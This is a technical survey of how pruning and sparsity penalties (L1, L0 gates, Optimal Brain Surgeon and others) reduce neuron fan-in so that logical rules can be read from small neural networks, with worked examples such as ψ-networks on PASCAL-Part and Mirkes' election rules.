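Shen and colleagues also derive the penalty from statistics, which gives a rough guide to its size. Suppose the target values contain random noise and, before seeing any data, we expect the weights to follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The most probable weights then minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 2v²/s, where v² is the variance of the noise and s is the expected spread of the weights. λ should therefore be larger when the data are noisier.

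### What the penalty leaves undone

An L1 penalty doesn't limit the number of inputs to any one neuron, because it depends only on the sum of absolute weights over the whole network. Suppose 12 connections survive among four neurons. The penalty can be the same whether each neuron keeps three connections or one keeps nine and the others keep one each, but the neurons' truth tables have 32 rows in total in the first case and 518 in the second.

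A neuron can keep many inputs even when few of the network's weights survive. In one of Shen and colleagues' time-series networks, 2,890 of 25,408 weights survived, an average of nine per neuron. But the single output neuron kept 43 of its 64 inputs, so its truth table would have almost nine trillion rows. The researchers had set a target for each layer in advance, including 45 connections for the last one, so the imbalance was partly their choice. A single λ for the whole network doesn't control how the remaining connections are distributed among neurons. *Fiedler Regularization* (Tam and Dunson, 2020) makes the related criticism that penalties like L1 treat all weights uniformly and ignore how the neurons are connected. L1 pulls each weight toward zero with the same strength whether its neuron has two inputs left or fifty.

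The penalty also shrinks the weights worth keeping, as when it reduced 2 to 1.5 in the single-weight example. If it shrinks the weights of the "fever AND cough" neuron from 4 to 3 and the bias adjusts from −6 to −4.5, the neuron's output for a patient with one symptom rises from 0.119 to 0.182, and its output for a patient with both falls from 0.881 to 0.818. The neuron's own rule is unchanged, but booleanisation now rounds its outputs by a larger amount, so errors become more likely when that rule is substituted into the next neuron's rule.

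Duplicated inputs cause another problem. If a data set contains both "fever" and "temperature above 38 °C", and the two always agree, only the sum of their weights affects the neuron's output. Weights of 2 and 0 have the same L1 penalty as weights of 1 and 1, although the first pair uses one connection and the second uses two. Gradient descent gives both weights identical updates while both are positive, so the final split depends on their starting values. A squared penalty is worse for limiting fan-in because it favours the even split (1² + 1² = 2, while 2² + 0² = 4). Splitting the weight can also cause pruning to remove a symptom entirely. A cut-off of 1.2 would remove both weights of 1, even though the symptom they represent has a combined weight of 2.

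For these reasons, researchers who need a fixed fan-in, such as Ciravegna and colleagues, follow the L1 penalty with pruning.

### Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting

In the 1990s, Masumi Ishikawa of the Kyushu Institute of Technology developed structural learning with forgetting, an early use of L1 penalties to make networks readable. "Forgetting" refers to the effect of the penalty, which shrinks every weight by a fixed amount at each step unless the training examples counteract it. *A New Method to Prune the Neural Network* (Wan, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2000) describes the method's three stages.

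The first stage trains the network with an ordinary L1 penalty to obtain a rough skeleton. The second adds a penalty on each hidden neuron's output h, proportional to the smaller of h and 1 − h. This penalty is zero when h is 0 or 1 and largest when h is 0.5, so it pushes hidden neurons towards the on/off behaviour that booleanisation assumes. The last stage, selective forgetting, keeps the penalty on hidden outputs but applies the L1 penalty only to weights below a threshold, so that large weights can grow back while small ones keep shrinking.

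Wan and colleagues compared forgetting with RPROP, a training algorithm without such a penalty, on classifying irises into three species using four measurements. For a network with four hidden neurons, forgetting gave sparser networks that also classified new flowers better when there were between 9 and 90 training flowers. With fewer or more training flowers, the methods classified about equally well. However, Wan and colleagues point out that penalty methods of this kind often fail to detect correlated elements of a network, as the duplicated symptoms illustrate.

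Ishikawa (1996), in *1996 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, chose λ, the amount of forgetting, with the Akaike information criterion, which balances a model's errors against its number of parameters. This did not produce rules of suitable complexity, so Ishikawa trained several networks with a limit on the number of inputs to each hidden neuron and kept the one that fitted best. On the iris data, three rules with at most three attributes each accounted for 148 of the 150 flowers. On thyroid data, four rules with two inputs each accounted for all 215 patients. Both sets of rules made fewer errors than C4.5, a tree-learning program. Data that mixed continuous and discrete inputs remained a problem.

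In a later version of the method, Ishikawa (2000) extracted a few dominant rules first and left the exceptions to later stages, so that a reader could start with the rules that explain most of the data.

### Penalties on groups of weights

Several later penalties apply L1 to units other than single weights. The group lasso, one of the variants that Shen and colleagues list, puts related weights into a group and penalises the group's length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Soft-thresholding then applies to this length, so the weights in a group either all go to zero or all stay nonzero. With λ = 0.5, a group with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 has a length of 0.5 and goes to zero. A group with weights of 0.3 and 2 has a length of about 2.02, and its weights shrink to about 0.23 and 1.51. Plain L1 would have set the 0.3 weight to zero, but here the larger weight keeps the group's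 length above λ.

If each group holds all the outgoing connections of one neuron, the group lasso removes entire neurons. This lowers the fan-in of every neuron that received their output, but it doesn't choose different inputs for different neurons. The exclusive group lasso removes individual connections within each group instead of whole groups. It squares the sum of the absolute weights in each group, so the pull toward zero on each weight grows with the group's total. If each group holds the incoming connections of one neuron, the pull is strongest for neurons with a large total weight. This can spread the zeros more evenly across neurons, but it doesn't set a maximum fan-in.

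Tam and Dunson propose an L1 penalty that varies with a connection's place in the network. Their method assigns each neuron a number, chosen so that strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers. It then multiplies the penalty on each connection by the squared difference between the numbers of the two neurons it joins. This weakens the links between loosely connected parts of the network. They designed the penalty to prevent overfitting, not to extract rules, and it does not limit the number of inputs to each neuron.

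### Penalising the number of connections

An L0 penalty is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, whatever their size. For the single weight considered earlier, it adds λ to the loss if w is nonzero and nothing otherwise. Keeping the weight at a adds λ to the loss, and deleting it adds ½a², so it is best to keep the weight if ½a² is greater than λ and to delete it otherwise. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 0.6 becomes 0, while a weight of 2 stays at 2 instead of shrinking to 1.5 as it would under an L1 penalty.

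Gradient descent can't use a count of nonzero weights as a penalty. Changing a weight from 0.4 to 0.3 leaves the count the same, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. In 2018, Louizos, Welling and Kingma published a method that avoids this problem by multiplying each weight, or each group of weights, by a gate between 0 and 1. During training, the method draws each gate's value from a smooth distribution, stretches it slightly beyond 0 and 1, and clips it back to that range, so the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The penalty is λ times the expected number of weights whose gates are above 0. This number changes smoothly as training adjusts each gate's probability of being above 0.

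Bergamin, Confalonieri and Aiolli (2025), in *(Sometimes) Less is More*, tested such gates on a network built to learn rules. Its layers alternate between AND and OR neurons, and its weights lie between 0 and 1. An AND neuron multiplies the terms 1 − w(1 − h), one for each input h with weight w. A weight of 0 makes the term 1, so the input has no effect, and a weight of 1 makes the term equal to the input. After training, every weight above 0.5 becomes a connection and the rest are removed. The rules can be read from the connections without truth tables, so an extra input adds one literal instead of doubling the work.

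Each gate in this test controlled all the outgoing connections of one neuron or network input. The baseline was the network's original training method, which uses a squared penalty and can also round a random share of the weights to 0 or 1 during training. The table gives averages from five-fold cross-validation, which trains and tests the model on five splits of the data. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. It is averaged over the classes here. Rule length is the total number of literals in all the rules, including references from one layer's rules to another's.

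| Data set | F1, original | F1, with gates | Rule length, original | Rule length, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.768 | 0.781 | 485.2 | 273.2 |
| Bank marketing | 0.718 | 0.731 | 516.0 | 610.4 |
| Connect-4 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 7,687.4 | 2,302.6 |
| Letter recognition | 0.810 | 0.655 | 7,334.6 | 1,779.0 |
| Magic04 (telescope) | 0.795 | 0.794 | 921.4 | 894.4 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 1.000 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
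| Wine | 0.932 | 0.906 | 39.6 | 34.4 |

The rules became shorter on six of the seven data sets, but the gates may not be the only reason. Bergamin and colleagues selected the best network size and rounding rate separately for each method. On Connect-4, for example, the original method used three hidden layers of 256 neurons and the gated one used a single layer. The two methods had the same settings only on the bank and telescope data, where the gates made the rules 18% longer on the bank data and 3% shorter on the telescope data.

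An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Integrating L0 regularization into Multi-layer Logical Perceptron for Interpretable Classification* (Jaimovitch-López, Bergamin and colleagues), compared networks of equal size with and without gates on Connect-4. When 90% of the weights were rounded during training, gates cut the rules of the largest network to about an eighth of their length, with a slight loss of performance. Without rounding, gates barely changed the length of the rules except in the largest network.

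Neither paper included an L1 penalty, so we can't tell from them whether gates work better than L1. Their results show that λ must be chosen as carefully for an L0 penalty as for an L1 penalty. Bergamin and colleagues used a λ of 0.001 on all seven data sets. In letter recognition, which has 26 classes, this cut the rule length by 76% but left too few rules to tell the letters apart, and F1 fell from 0.810 to 0.655. They suggest a smaller λ for such cases and leave the tuning to future work.

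## How does iterative pruning bring every neuron down to a few inputs?

An L1 penalty doesn't limit how many inputs a neuron has, so Ciravegna and colleagues follow it with pruning. Their ψ-network is a small network of sigmoid neurons that takes named concepts as inputs, and they read rules from it neuron by neuron.

### The procedure

The user first sets a target fan-in, q, of at least 2. The method then has four steps:

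1. Train the network with an L1 penalty.
2. In every neuron with more than q inputs, delete the connection whose weight has the smallest absolute value. This is called magnitude pruning.
3. Retrain for a few epochs (passes through the training data) with the same loss as before, so that the remaining weights can adapt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every neuron has exactly q inputs.

Since every neuron loses a connection in the same round, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of neurons. If the largest starting fan-in is n, the procedure takes n − q rounds.

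Ciravegna and colleagues tested the method with q = 2 on PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs labelled with 64 kinds of object and object part. In one version, the ψ-network for each kind had 64 inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output neuron, which makes 650 connections. The output neuron reaches its quota after 8 rounds and the hidden neurons after 62.

At that point 22 connections remain, but only six affect the output, because the output neuron uses two hidden neurons with two inputs each. The final rule can therefore contain at most four of the 64 concepts. The rule for bicycles uses four, requiring a chainwheel, no cow, and either a handlebar or a saddle. A second hidden layer raises the maximum to eight concepts.

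One weakness of this schedule is that the output neuron loses eight of its ten hidden neurons while each hidden neuron still has at least 56 inputs. A hidden neuron that is useful with 56 inputs may be much less useful with two, but by then pruning has removed the eight that could have replaced it.

### Why connections go one at a time

Suppose a neuron has four inputs and q = 2. Inputs A and A′ are exact duplicates, like "fever" and "temperature above 38 °C" in the earlier example. A and A′ each have a weight of 0.6, B has 0.9 and C has 0.8. Together, A and A′ add 1.2 to the neuron's total, more than either B or C. But if we prune straight to two inputs, we keep B and C and lose both copies of the most influential input.

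Removing one connection per round avoids this:

| Stage | A | A′ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After deleting A′ | 0.6 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After retraining | 1.2 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After deleting C | 1.2 | – | 0.9 | – |

Retraining raises A to about 1.2 because the neuron's output and the L1 penalty both depend only on the duplicates' combined weight. Under a squared penalty, A would settle somewhat below 1.2.

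This works only if the retraining is long enough. If a few epochs raise A only to 0.75, the next round deletes A instead of C, and the result is the same as pruning all at once. Gradual pruning also never restores a deleted input, even if a later deletion would have made it useful again.

In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) use a simpler schedule for the same kind of network. They train for half of the planned epochs, prune every neuron to its quota of 2 to 9 inputs, and then train the remaining weights for the other half. This is easier to run than dozens of pruning rounds, but the network isn't retrained between deletions, so the neuron in the example would lose both A and A′.

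### A quota for each neuron or a threshold for the whole network

A common alternative is to delete every weight whose absolute value is below a single threshold. Like the L1 penalty, this doesn't control how the surviving connections are distributed among neurons, so one neuron can still keep dozens of inputs. Limiting each neuron to q inputs guarantees that its table has at most 2^q rows.

A threshold can also prune two neurons differently when they compute the same rule. If two neurons both compute AND, one with weights of 8 and the other with weights of 4, a threshold of 5 leaves the first neuron intact and deletes both inputs of the second. A quota compares weights only within a neuron, so differences in overall weight size between neurons don't matter.

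The drawback of a quota is that it is the same for every neuron. A neuron that needs only one input keeps a second one, and a neuron that should compute "at least 3 of these 5" gets only two inputs, so it can't do this unless other neurons compute part of the function. *Logic Explained Networks* reports that quotas greatly reduce accuracy.

Ciravegna and colleagues therefore also offer a milder method, which removes whole input concepts instead of individual connections. For each concept, they compute the square root of the sum of its squared outgoing weights and divide it by the largest value for any concept. They then delete every concept that scores below 0.5. If 12 concepts remain, each neuron in the first hidden layer can still have 12 inputs, and neurons in later layers have no limit on their inputs. They can extract a rule for the whole network, but they can no longer read the network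 neuron by neuron.

### Setiono's method: prune until accuracy falls

In the 1990s, Rudy Setiono of the National University of Singapore developed a method that limits the loss of accuracy instead of the fan-in. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, describe it for networks with one hidden layer. During training, each weight w adds the following penalty to the loss:

ε₁ · βw²/(1 + βw²) + ε₂ · w²

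The fraction is close to 0 for a small weight and levels off near 1 for a large one, so it works as a rough count of the connections in use. With β = 10, it is 0.09 for a weight of 0.1, 0.91 for a weight of 1 and 0.99 for a weight of 3. Unlike L1, it barely penalises a weight for growing from 1 to 3. The other term keeps weights from becoming extremely large. *A Penalty-Function Approach for Pruning Feedforward Neural Networks* (Setiono, 1997) tested a two-part penalty of this kind on standard problems and often found networks with fewer connections than earlier researchers had reported.

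The pruning test looks at two weights, the weight w from an input to a hidden neuron and the weight v from that hidden neuron to an output. It allows the deletion of w if

|v · w| ≤ 4η₂

for every output neuron, where η₂ is a small number that the user chooses. The reason for the 4 is that a sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. Deleting w changes the hidden neuron's output by at most |w|, which changes the output neuron's total by at most |v · w| and its final output by at most a quarter of that, or η₂. Suppose the output was within η₁ of the correct value of 0 or 1. If η₁ + η₂ is less than 0.5, the output stays on the correct side of 0.5 after the deletion.

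This guarantee covers a single deletion, but the algorithm deletes every connection that passes the test before it retrains, so several small changes could add up to an error. If no connection passes, it still deletes the input connection with the smallest product. It stops when retraining can no longer restore accuracy to an acceptable level, which Lu and colleagues set at 90% in their experiments.

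Ranking connections to different hidden neurons by the product can give a very different order from ranking them by weight alone. A connection with w = 2 and v = 0.05 has a product of 0.1, while one with w = 0.3 and v = 4 has a product of 1.2, so the connection with the larger weight ranks lower. Within a single hidden neuron, however, all the inputs share the same outgoing weights, so the product and the magnitude give the same order. A method with a quota per neuron can therefore ignore v.

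Lu and colleagues illustrated the method with 1,000 artificial records that fall into two groups according to age and salary. They converted the data into 86 on/off inputs and started with four hidden neurons. Pruning removed more than 95% of the connections and left 17. Three hidden neurons remained, with 4, 2 and 5 inputs, and the network classified 96.3% of the training records correctly.

These fan-ins are small enough to list every input combination, but the method did not guarantee fan-ins this small. Lu and colleagues warn that rules can be long and complex even for a neuron with seven inputs. They also point out that requiring higher accuracy leaves more connections in place.

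### Splitting hidden neurons that keep too many inputs

*Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) replaces each hidden neuron that still has too many inputs after pruning with a small network. Suppose a neuron has 12 inputs left, and its outputs on the training data cluster around −1, 0 and 1. The new network has the same 12 inputs, a new hidden layer and three output neurons, one for each cluster. It learns to predict which cluster the old neuron's output falls into, and the same algorithm then prunes it. If one of its hidden neurons still has too many inputs, the method replaces that neuron in the same way.

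Lu and colleagues rarely needed this splitting step, and their one example is a genetics problem with 60 attributes. The step can also fail, in which case splitting stops because a new network cannot simplify the connections any further. Even when it succeeds, each split adds a layer of unnamed hidden concepts, and Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slow readers down more than extra lines do.

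### Logically transparent networks

Alexander Gorban, Evgeny Mirkes and their colleagues in Krasnoyarsk, Russia, developed a method that reduces the largest number of inputs to any neuron step by step. In *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev call this uniform simplification and aim for two or three inputs per neuron, because a statement built from so few parts is easy to interpret and name. They remove one element at a time and retrain the network after each removal. They object to training with a penalty and then deleting all the near-zero weights at once, because this gives the user little control over the final network's structure.

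In *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, Mirkes (2020) describes a procedure that, in each round, finds the neuron with the most inputs and deletes its least important connection. If retraining then doesn't bring the loss below a set threshold, the procedure restores the last saved network and stops. It therefore preserves accuracy but may miss the target number of inputs, which a quota would always reach, however much accuracy was lost.

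Deleting one connection per round across the whole network is also slower than deleting one per neuron. The 650-connection network for PASCAL-Part would need 628 rounds instead of 62. For large networks, Mirkes suggests a faster version that starts by deleting half of all the elements at once. If retraining fails, it undoes the deletion and tries half as many.

After reducing the fan-in, Mirkes rounds every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and replaces each sigmoid with a step function. If the network still works and no neuron has more than three inputs, he calls it "logically transparent". Each neuron then has a very simple rule. With inputs coded as 1 for yes and −1 for no, three weights of 1 and no bias give "at least two of these three". Two weights of 1 give OR with a bias of 1 and AND with a bias of −1. A weight of −1 negates its input.

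Mirkes applied the method to the 31 US presidential elections from 1860 to 1980, each described by the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions. The starting networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons. One of them shrank to three neurons, which he put into words as follows:

- Governance is inadequate if at least two of these hold: the incumbent party had a serious contest for its nomination, the economy was in recession, or the president made no major policy changes.
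- The situation is unstable if at least two of these hold: a third party was a major force, the incumbent party had a serious contest for its nomination, or the country had major social unrest.
- The challenging party wins if governance is inadequate or the situation is unstable.

Mirkes came up with the labels "inadequate governance" and "political instability". The pruning produced only the groups of three questions, and a person had to decide what each group had in common.

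Another network, trained on the same elections, produced a different set of rules that also used economic growth and whether the candidate was the sitting president. Together, the two sets involve seven yes-or-no questions, which have 128 possible combinations of answers. The sets make the same prediction for 98 combinations and opposite predictions for the other 30. The 31 elections in the data are too few to determine which set is right, so Mirkes recommends collecting new data on the combinations where the predictions differ. A rule extracted after pruning may therefore describe its network perfectly but be only one of several rules that fit the data.

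Of the eight pruned networks that Mirkes shows, two failed the test because an output neuron kept five inputs. One of the two was a single neuron that solved the whole problem, so it had fewer neurons than any of the transparent networks but more inputs per neuron. When pruning does not produce a transparent network, Mirkes suggests starting again with more layers or more neurons, so that each neuron handles a smaller part of the problem.

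### Does a small weight mean an unimportant input?

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weight on the assumption that this does the least damage. The assumption is reasonable for on/off inputs, because the weight is how much the neuron's total changes when the input switches on. But the size of the weight doesn't reflect how often the input is on or whether other inputs could replace it.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed a more careful measure in 1990. At the end of ordinary training, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is zero, so the damage from a deletion depends on the loss's curvature. If h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w, setting w to zero raises the loss by about

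½ · h · w²

This quantity is called the weight's saliency. For a sigmoid neuron, h tends to be small for an input that is rarely on. Suppose a symptom that affects one patient in 1,000 has a weight of 3 and an h of 0.0001, while a symptom that affects half the patients has a weight of 1 and an h of 0.05. Their saliencies are 0.00045 and 0.025. Magnitude pruning would delete the common symptom's weight because it is smaller, which would do more than 50 times as much damage as deleting the rare symptom's weight.

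Le Cun and colleagues tested their saliency measure on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that recognised handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the training loss significantly less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that the results did not fit on the same graph. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights with almost no change in performance on training or test data.

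The formula predicted the increase in loss well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights, but then underestimated it. One reason is that it adds up the damage from each deletion as if the others had not happened. With the duplicated inputs, for example, deleting A′ does little harm if A can replace it, but deleting A afterwards does a lot of harm.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, took these interactions into account in a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon. It uses the Hessian matrix H, which contains the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. The damage from deleting weight number i is then

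wᵢ² / (2 · [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

where [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the i-th number on the diagonal of the inverse matrix. This is the increase in loss after the remaining weights have adjusted to the deletion as well as they can, and the method also calculates those adjustments. For the duplicated inputs, it gives a damage of almost zero for deleting A′ and raises A from 0.6 to about 1.2 in the same step, without any retraining.

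Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a tiny network trained to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each method deleted a different one of the network's nine weights. Retraining could not restore the correct function after magnitude pruning or Optimal Brain Damage, while Optimal Brain Surgeon preserved it without retraining. From other starting points, the two simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. Hassibi and Stork concluded that it is "simply wishful thinking" to expect retraining to repair many wrong deletions.

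This example is weak evidence against the method of Ciravegna and colleagues, because each neuron in the network has only two inputs apart from its bias, and a quota of 2 would have removed none of them. The results on the MONK's problems, three standard tests based on logical rules, are more relevant. Networks pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon had 14, 15 and 4 weights and matched the accuracy of earlier networks with 58, 39 and 39. Hassibi and Stork say that the pruned networks were simple enough for an extraction method like Towell and Shavlik's to recover the original rules.

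Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, found that the retraining needed after Optimal Brain Damage may make a network predict less well on new data. They suggest that retraining puts back some of the noise that pruning had removed.

The main argument for pruning by magnitude is that it needs little computation and memory. The Hessian of Le Cun and colleagues' network has about 6.5 million entries, and the Hessian of a modern network with billions of weights would be impossible to store. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Pruning Algorithms*, describe the direct alternative of setting each weight to zero in turn and measuring the change in error. The computation for one pass grows with the number of training examples times the square of the number of weights.

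The networks used for rule extraction are small enough that both computing the Hessian and testing every weight directly are practical. The Hessian of the 650-connection network has 422,500 entries. Testing every weight directly on the 9,092 training images of PASCAL-Part would take roughly 4 billion elementary steps, which a modern computer can do in seconds. But the direct test measures the damage before retraining, so it would overrate both A and A′.

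Gorban and colleagues chose a measure that takes less computation, based on the slope of the loss multiplied by the change that pruning would make to the weight. The slope of the total loss is zero at the end of ordinary training, so they average it over several points close to the trained weights. Mirkes instead averages the size of the slope over individual training examples, where it is usually not zero, and over several epochs, so that the ranking depends less on when pruning begins.

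An L1 penalty makes magnitude a better guide than it is after ordinary training. At the end of training with L1, the slope of the loss with respect to each surviving weight has size λ instead of zero. Deleting a weight therefore raises the loss by about

λ|w| + ½ · h · w²

before the other weights adapt. For a weight smaller than 2λ/h, the first term is the larger of the two, and it depends only on the weight's magnitude. Curvature matters more for larger weights, which the procedure reaches in its last rounds.

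In research on pruning individual weights from large modern networks, magnitude is still the usual criterion because it takes little computation and works very well. Those networks typically keep many connections per neuron, so the remaining ones can often compensate for a poor choice. A neuron going from three inputs to two has much less room for error, and the last deletion determines which two concepts appear in its rule. At that stage, it may be worth trying each of the three deletions separately, retraining each time, and keeping the best result.

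## How are rules read from a pruned network?

The meaning of a rule read from a pruned network depends on what the network learned to compute. The ψ-network, for example, learns how an image classifier's outputs relate to one another.

### A second network on top of the classifier

The classifier, f, takes an image x and gives each of n classes a score between 0 and 1, written f₁(x) to fₙ(x). An image can belong to several classes at once, such as "bicycle", "saddle" and "man". The ψ-network takes these n scores as inputs and has m outputs, ψ₁ to ψₘ, also between 0 and 1. Each output stands for one rule, and a value near 1 means that the rule holds for the image. The rules are known only after training and pruning, when they are read from the truth tables.

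In *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, Ciravegna and colleagues first train the classifier alone for 25 epochs. They then alternate between training the ψ-network for 10 epochs and the classifier for 25. They warn that training everything together from the start might let the rule-learning objectives dominate. In *On the Two-fold Role of Logic Constraints in Deep Learning*, Ciravegna (2022) compared alternating training with training the classifier first and then updating both networks at once. Alternating gave the better classifier, but the comparison used a single random start.

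The penalties that train the ψ-network also train the classifier, so the rules describe a classifier whose outputs have partly shifted to fit them. To explain an existing classifier without changing it, we would have to keep its weights fixed and train only the ψ-network.

### Choosing what the rules are about

If the user has no particular class in mind, the ψ-network learns to sort the images into groups, with one rule per group. Its outputs are first converted into probabilities that add up to 1:

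Pⱼ(x) = e^(βψⱼ) / (e^(βψ₁) + … + e^(βψₘ))

The constant β makes Pⱼ close to 1 when ψⱼ is 1 and the other outputs are 0. With ten outputs, a β of 6.8 makes it 0.99, whereas a β of 1 would make it only 0.23. Training then minimises

L_MI = −H(Ψ) + H(Ψ|Y)

Both terms are entropies, which measure how evenly probability is spread. We calculate H(Ψ) by averaging each Pⱼ over all the images and taking −Σ p log p of the m averages. H(Ψ) is largest when all the rules apply equally often. We calculate H(Ψ|Y) by taking −Σ p log p for each image separately and averaging the results. H(Ψ|Y) is smallest when each image clearly activates one rule. The difference H(Ψ) − H(Ψ|Y) is the mutual information between the class scores and the rules.

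Suppose there are two rules and we use logarithms to base 2. If one rule clearly applies to half of the images and the other to the rest, the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. If both rules are equally active on every image, it is 1 − 1 = 0. If the first rule applies to every image and the second to none, it is 0 − 0 = 0. Maximising mutual information needs no labels, but it favours groups of equal size even if the images don't naturally fall into such groups.

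Ciravegna and colleagues call these rules local, because each one holds only for its own group. They also derive global rules, which should hold for every image. Since every image should activate at least one local rule, joining all the local rules with OR should give a statement that is always true. They rewrite this statement as an AND of ORs, called conjunctive normal form, and each OR is a global rule.

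For example, the local rules "beard AND tie" and "NOT beard AND lipstick" give four global rules: "beard OR lipstick", "tie OR NOT beard", "tie OR lipstick" and "beard OR NOT beard". The last is true of any image, so it is uninformative. The conversion can also make the statement exponentially longer.

A user who wants to know about one class, such as "bicycle", can choose between two other aims. In both, a separate ψ-network learns about the chosen class, number i, from the scores of the other classes. Its input for class i is always 0, since otherwise it could simply copy that score. The losses, each summed over all the images, are

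L_IF = Σ max(0, fᵢ(x) − ψ(f(x)))

L_IFF = Σ |fᵢ(x) − ψ(f(x))|

The IF loss penalises the ψ-network only when its output is lower than the class score. If the bicycle score is 0.9 and ψ is 0.3, the penalty is 0.6, but if the score is 0.2 and ψ is 0.9, there is no penalty. The resulting rule gives a necessary condition for the class, such as "if there is a bicycle, then there is a saddle or a handlebar". The IFF loss, short for "if and only if", penalises differences in both directions, so the penalty in the second example is 0.7. Its rule should be true for images with a bicycle and false for all others.

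A ψ-network that always outputs 1 would have an IF loss of zero. To prevent this, Ciravegna and colleagues also train the network on the correct labels for the chosen class. If that class is "bicycle", the labels push ψ towards 0 on labelled images without a bicycle, so in practice the IF aim lies between a pure necessary condition and the IFF aim.

### Substituting the rules layer by layer

Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate the extraction with a network of four class scores, three hidden neurons and two outputs. Every neuron has a fan-in of 2. The table gives each neuron's output for the four combinations of its inputs, and the rule obtained by rounding those outputs.

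| Neuron | Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | f₁, f₃ | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | NOT f₁ AND f₃ |
| h₂ | f₂, f₄ | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | f₂ AND NOT f₄ |
| h₃ | f₂, f₃ | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | f₂ OR f₃ |
| ψ₁ | h₁, h₃ | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | NOT h₃ |
| ψ₂ | h₂, h₃ | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | h₂ OR NOT h₃ |

The first output, ψ₁, rounds to 1 in both rows where h₃ is 0 and to 0 in both rows where h₃ is 1. Its rule is therefore "NOT h₃", and h₁ drops out. Substituting the rule for h₃ gives

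ψ₁ = NOT (f₂ OR f₃) = NOT f₂ AND NOT f₃

The second output rounds to 0 only when h₂ is 0 and h₃ is 1, so its rule is "h₂ OR NOT h₃". Substituting both hidden rules gives

ψ₂ = (f₂ AND NOT f₄) OR (NOT f₂ AND NOT f₃)

Two rows in the output tables can never occur. The row with h₁ = 1 and h₃ = 0 is impossible because h₁ is 1 only when f₃ is 1, which also makes h₃ 1. The row with h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 0 is impossible because f₂ ensures that h₃ is 1 whenever h₂ is 1. We can identify these don't-care rows from the hidden rules, without looking at any data.

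Changing the output in an impossible row can lengthen the intermediate rule, but it can't change which inputs satisfy the final rule. If ψ₂ had a 0 in its impossible row, its rule would be "(h₂ AND h₃) OR (NOT h₂ AND NOT h₃)", with four literals instead of two. After substitution and simplification, it would again become "(f₂ AND NOT f₄) OR (NOT f₂ AND NOT f₃)".

### A mismatch in the example

Booleanisation makes the rule for ψ₁ differ slightly from the network. The example doesn't include the weights, but a bias of 1.4 and weights of 3.2 for h₁ and −5 for h₃ reproduce all four of ψ₁'s outputs to one decimal place.

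Now suppose that f₁ and f₂ are 0 and f₃ is 1. The hidden neurons output h₁ = 1.0 and h₃ = 0.8, so the total for ψ₁ is 1.4 + 3.2 − 4.0 = 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is 0.65, which rounds to 1. But the extracted rule gives 0, because it rounds h₃ up to 1 before passing it on.

With these weights, the rule and the network agree on the other seven combinations of f₁, f₂ and f₃, so the rule's fidelity is 87.5% if all eight combinations are equally common. The network actually computes "NOT f₂ AND (NOT f₁ OR NOT f₃)", which depends on f₁, an input that doesn't appear in the extracted rule.

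For a network this small, we can avoid the problem by running the network on every combination of its inputs and rounding only the final output. With a fan-in of 2, that takes at most 16 combinations for a network with one hidden layer and 256 for a network with two. The resulting rule is exact for on/off inputs, but it no longer shows what each hidden neuron contributes. The rule also rounds the classifier's scores, which is another source of error.

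### The first version, tested on digits

Ciravegna and colleagues introduced the ψ-network in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation* (April 2020). This version had only the mutual-information aim, so a user couldn't ask about a particular class. It also used the opposite output convention, with 0 meaning that a rule held, and rounded a neuron's output up to 1 only if it exceeded 0.75. The later paper added the IF and IFF aims and the global rules, and lowered the rounding threshold to 0.5.

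The main test used images of handwritten digits. The classifier had 12 outputs, one for each digit plus "even" and "odd", and Ciravegna and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if all 12 were right. Adding the ψ-network raised accuracy from 31.7% to 46.5% with one labelled example per class, and from 84.5% to 86.7% with 100 per class.

Rules were extracted from networks without hidden layers. With ten outputs and a fan-in of 2, the rules included "Nine AND NOT Even" and "either Odd or Even, but not both". The second rule is XOR, which a single neuron can't compute. The exclusive part probably comes from the extraction method, which considers only input combinations that occur in the training data. If a neuron computes "Odd OR Even" and the classifier never predicts both together, the method leaves out the truth-table row where both are true, which is the only row where OR and XOR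 differ.

With two outputs and a fan-in of 6, one of the rules was

Even AND NOT Odd AND NOT One AND NOT Five AND NOT Nine AND (Eight OR NOT Eight)

The bracket is always true, and a digit that isn't odd can't be one, five or nine, so for a correctly classified digit the rule simplifies to "Even". Ciravegna and colleagues concluded that rules become less readable as fan-in increases. The number of outputs also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fan-in, but in this example the four extra inputs made the rule longer without adding information.

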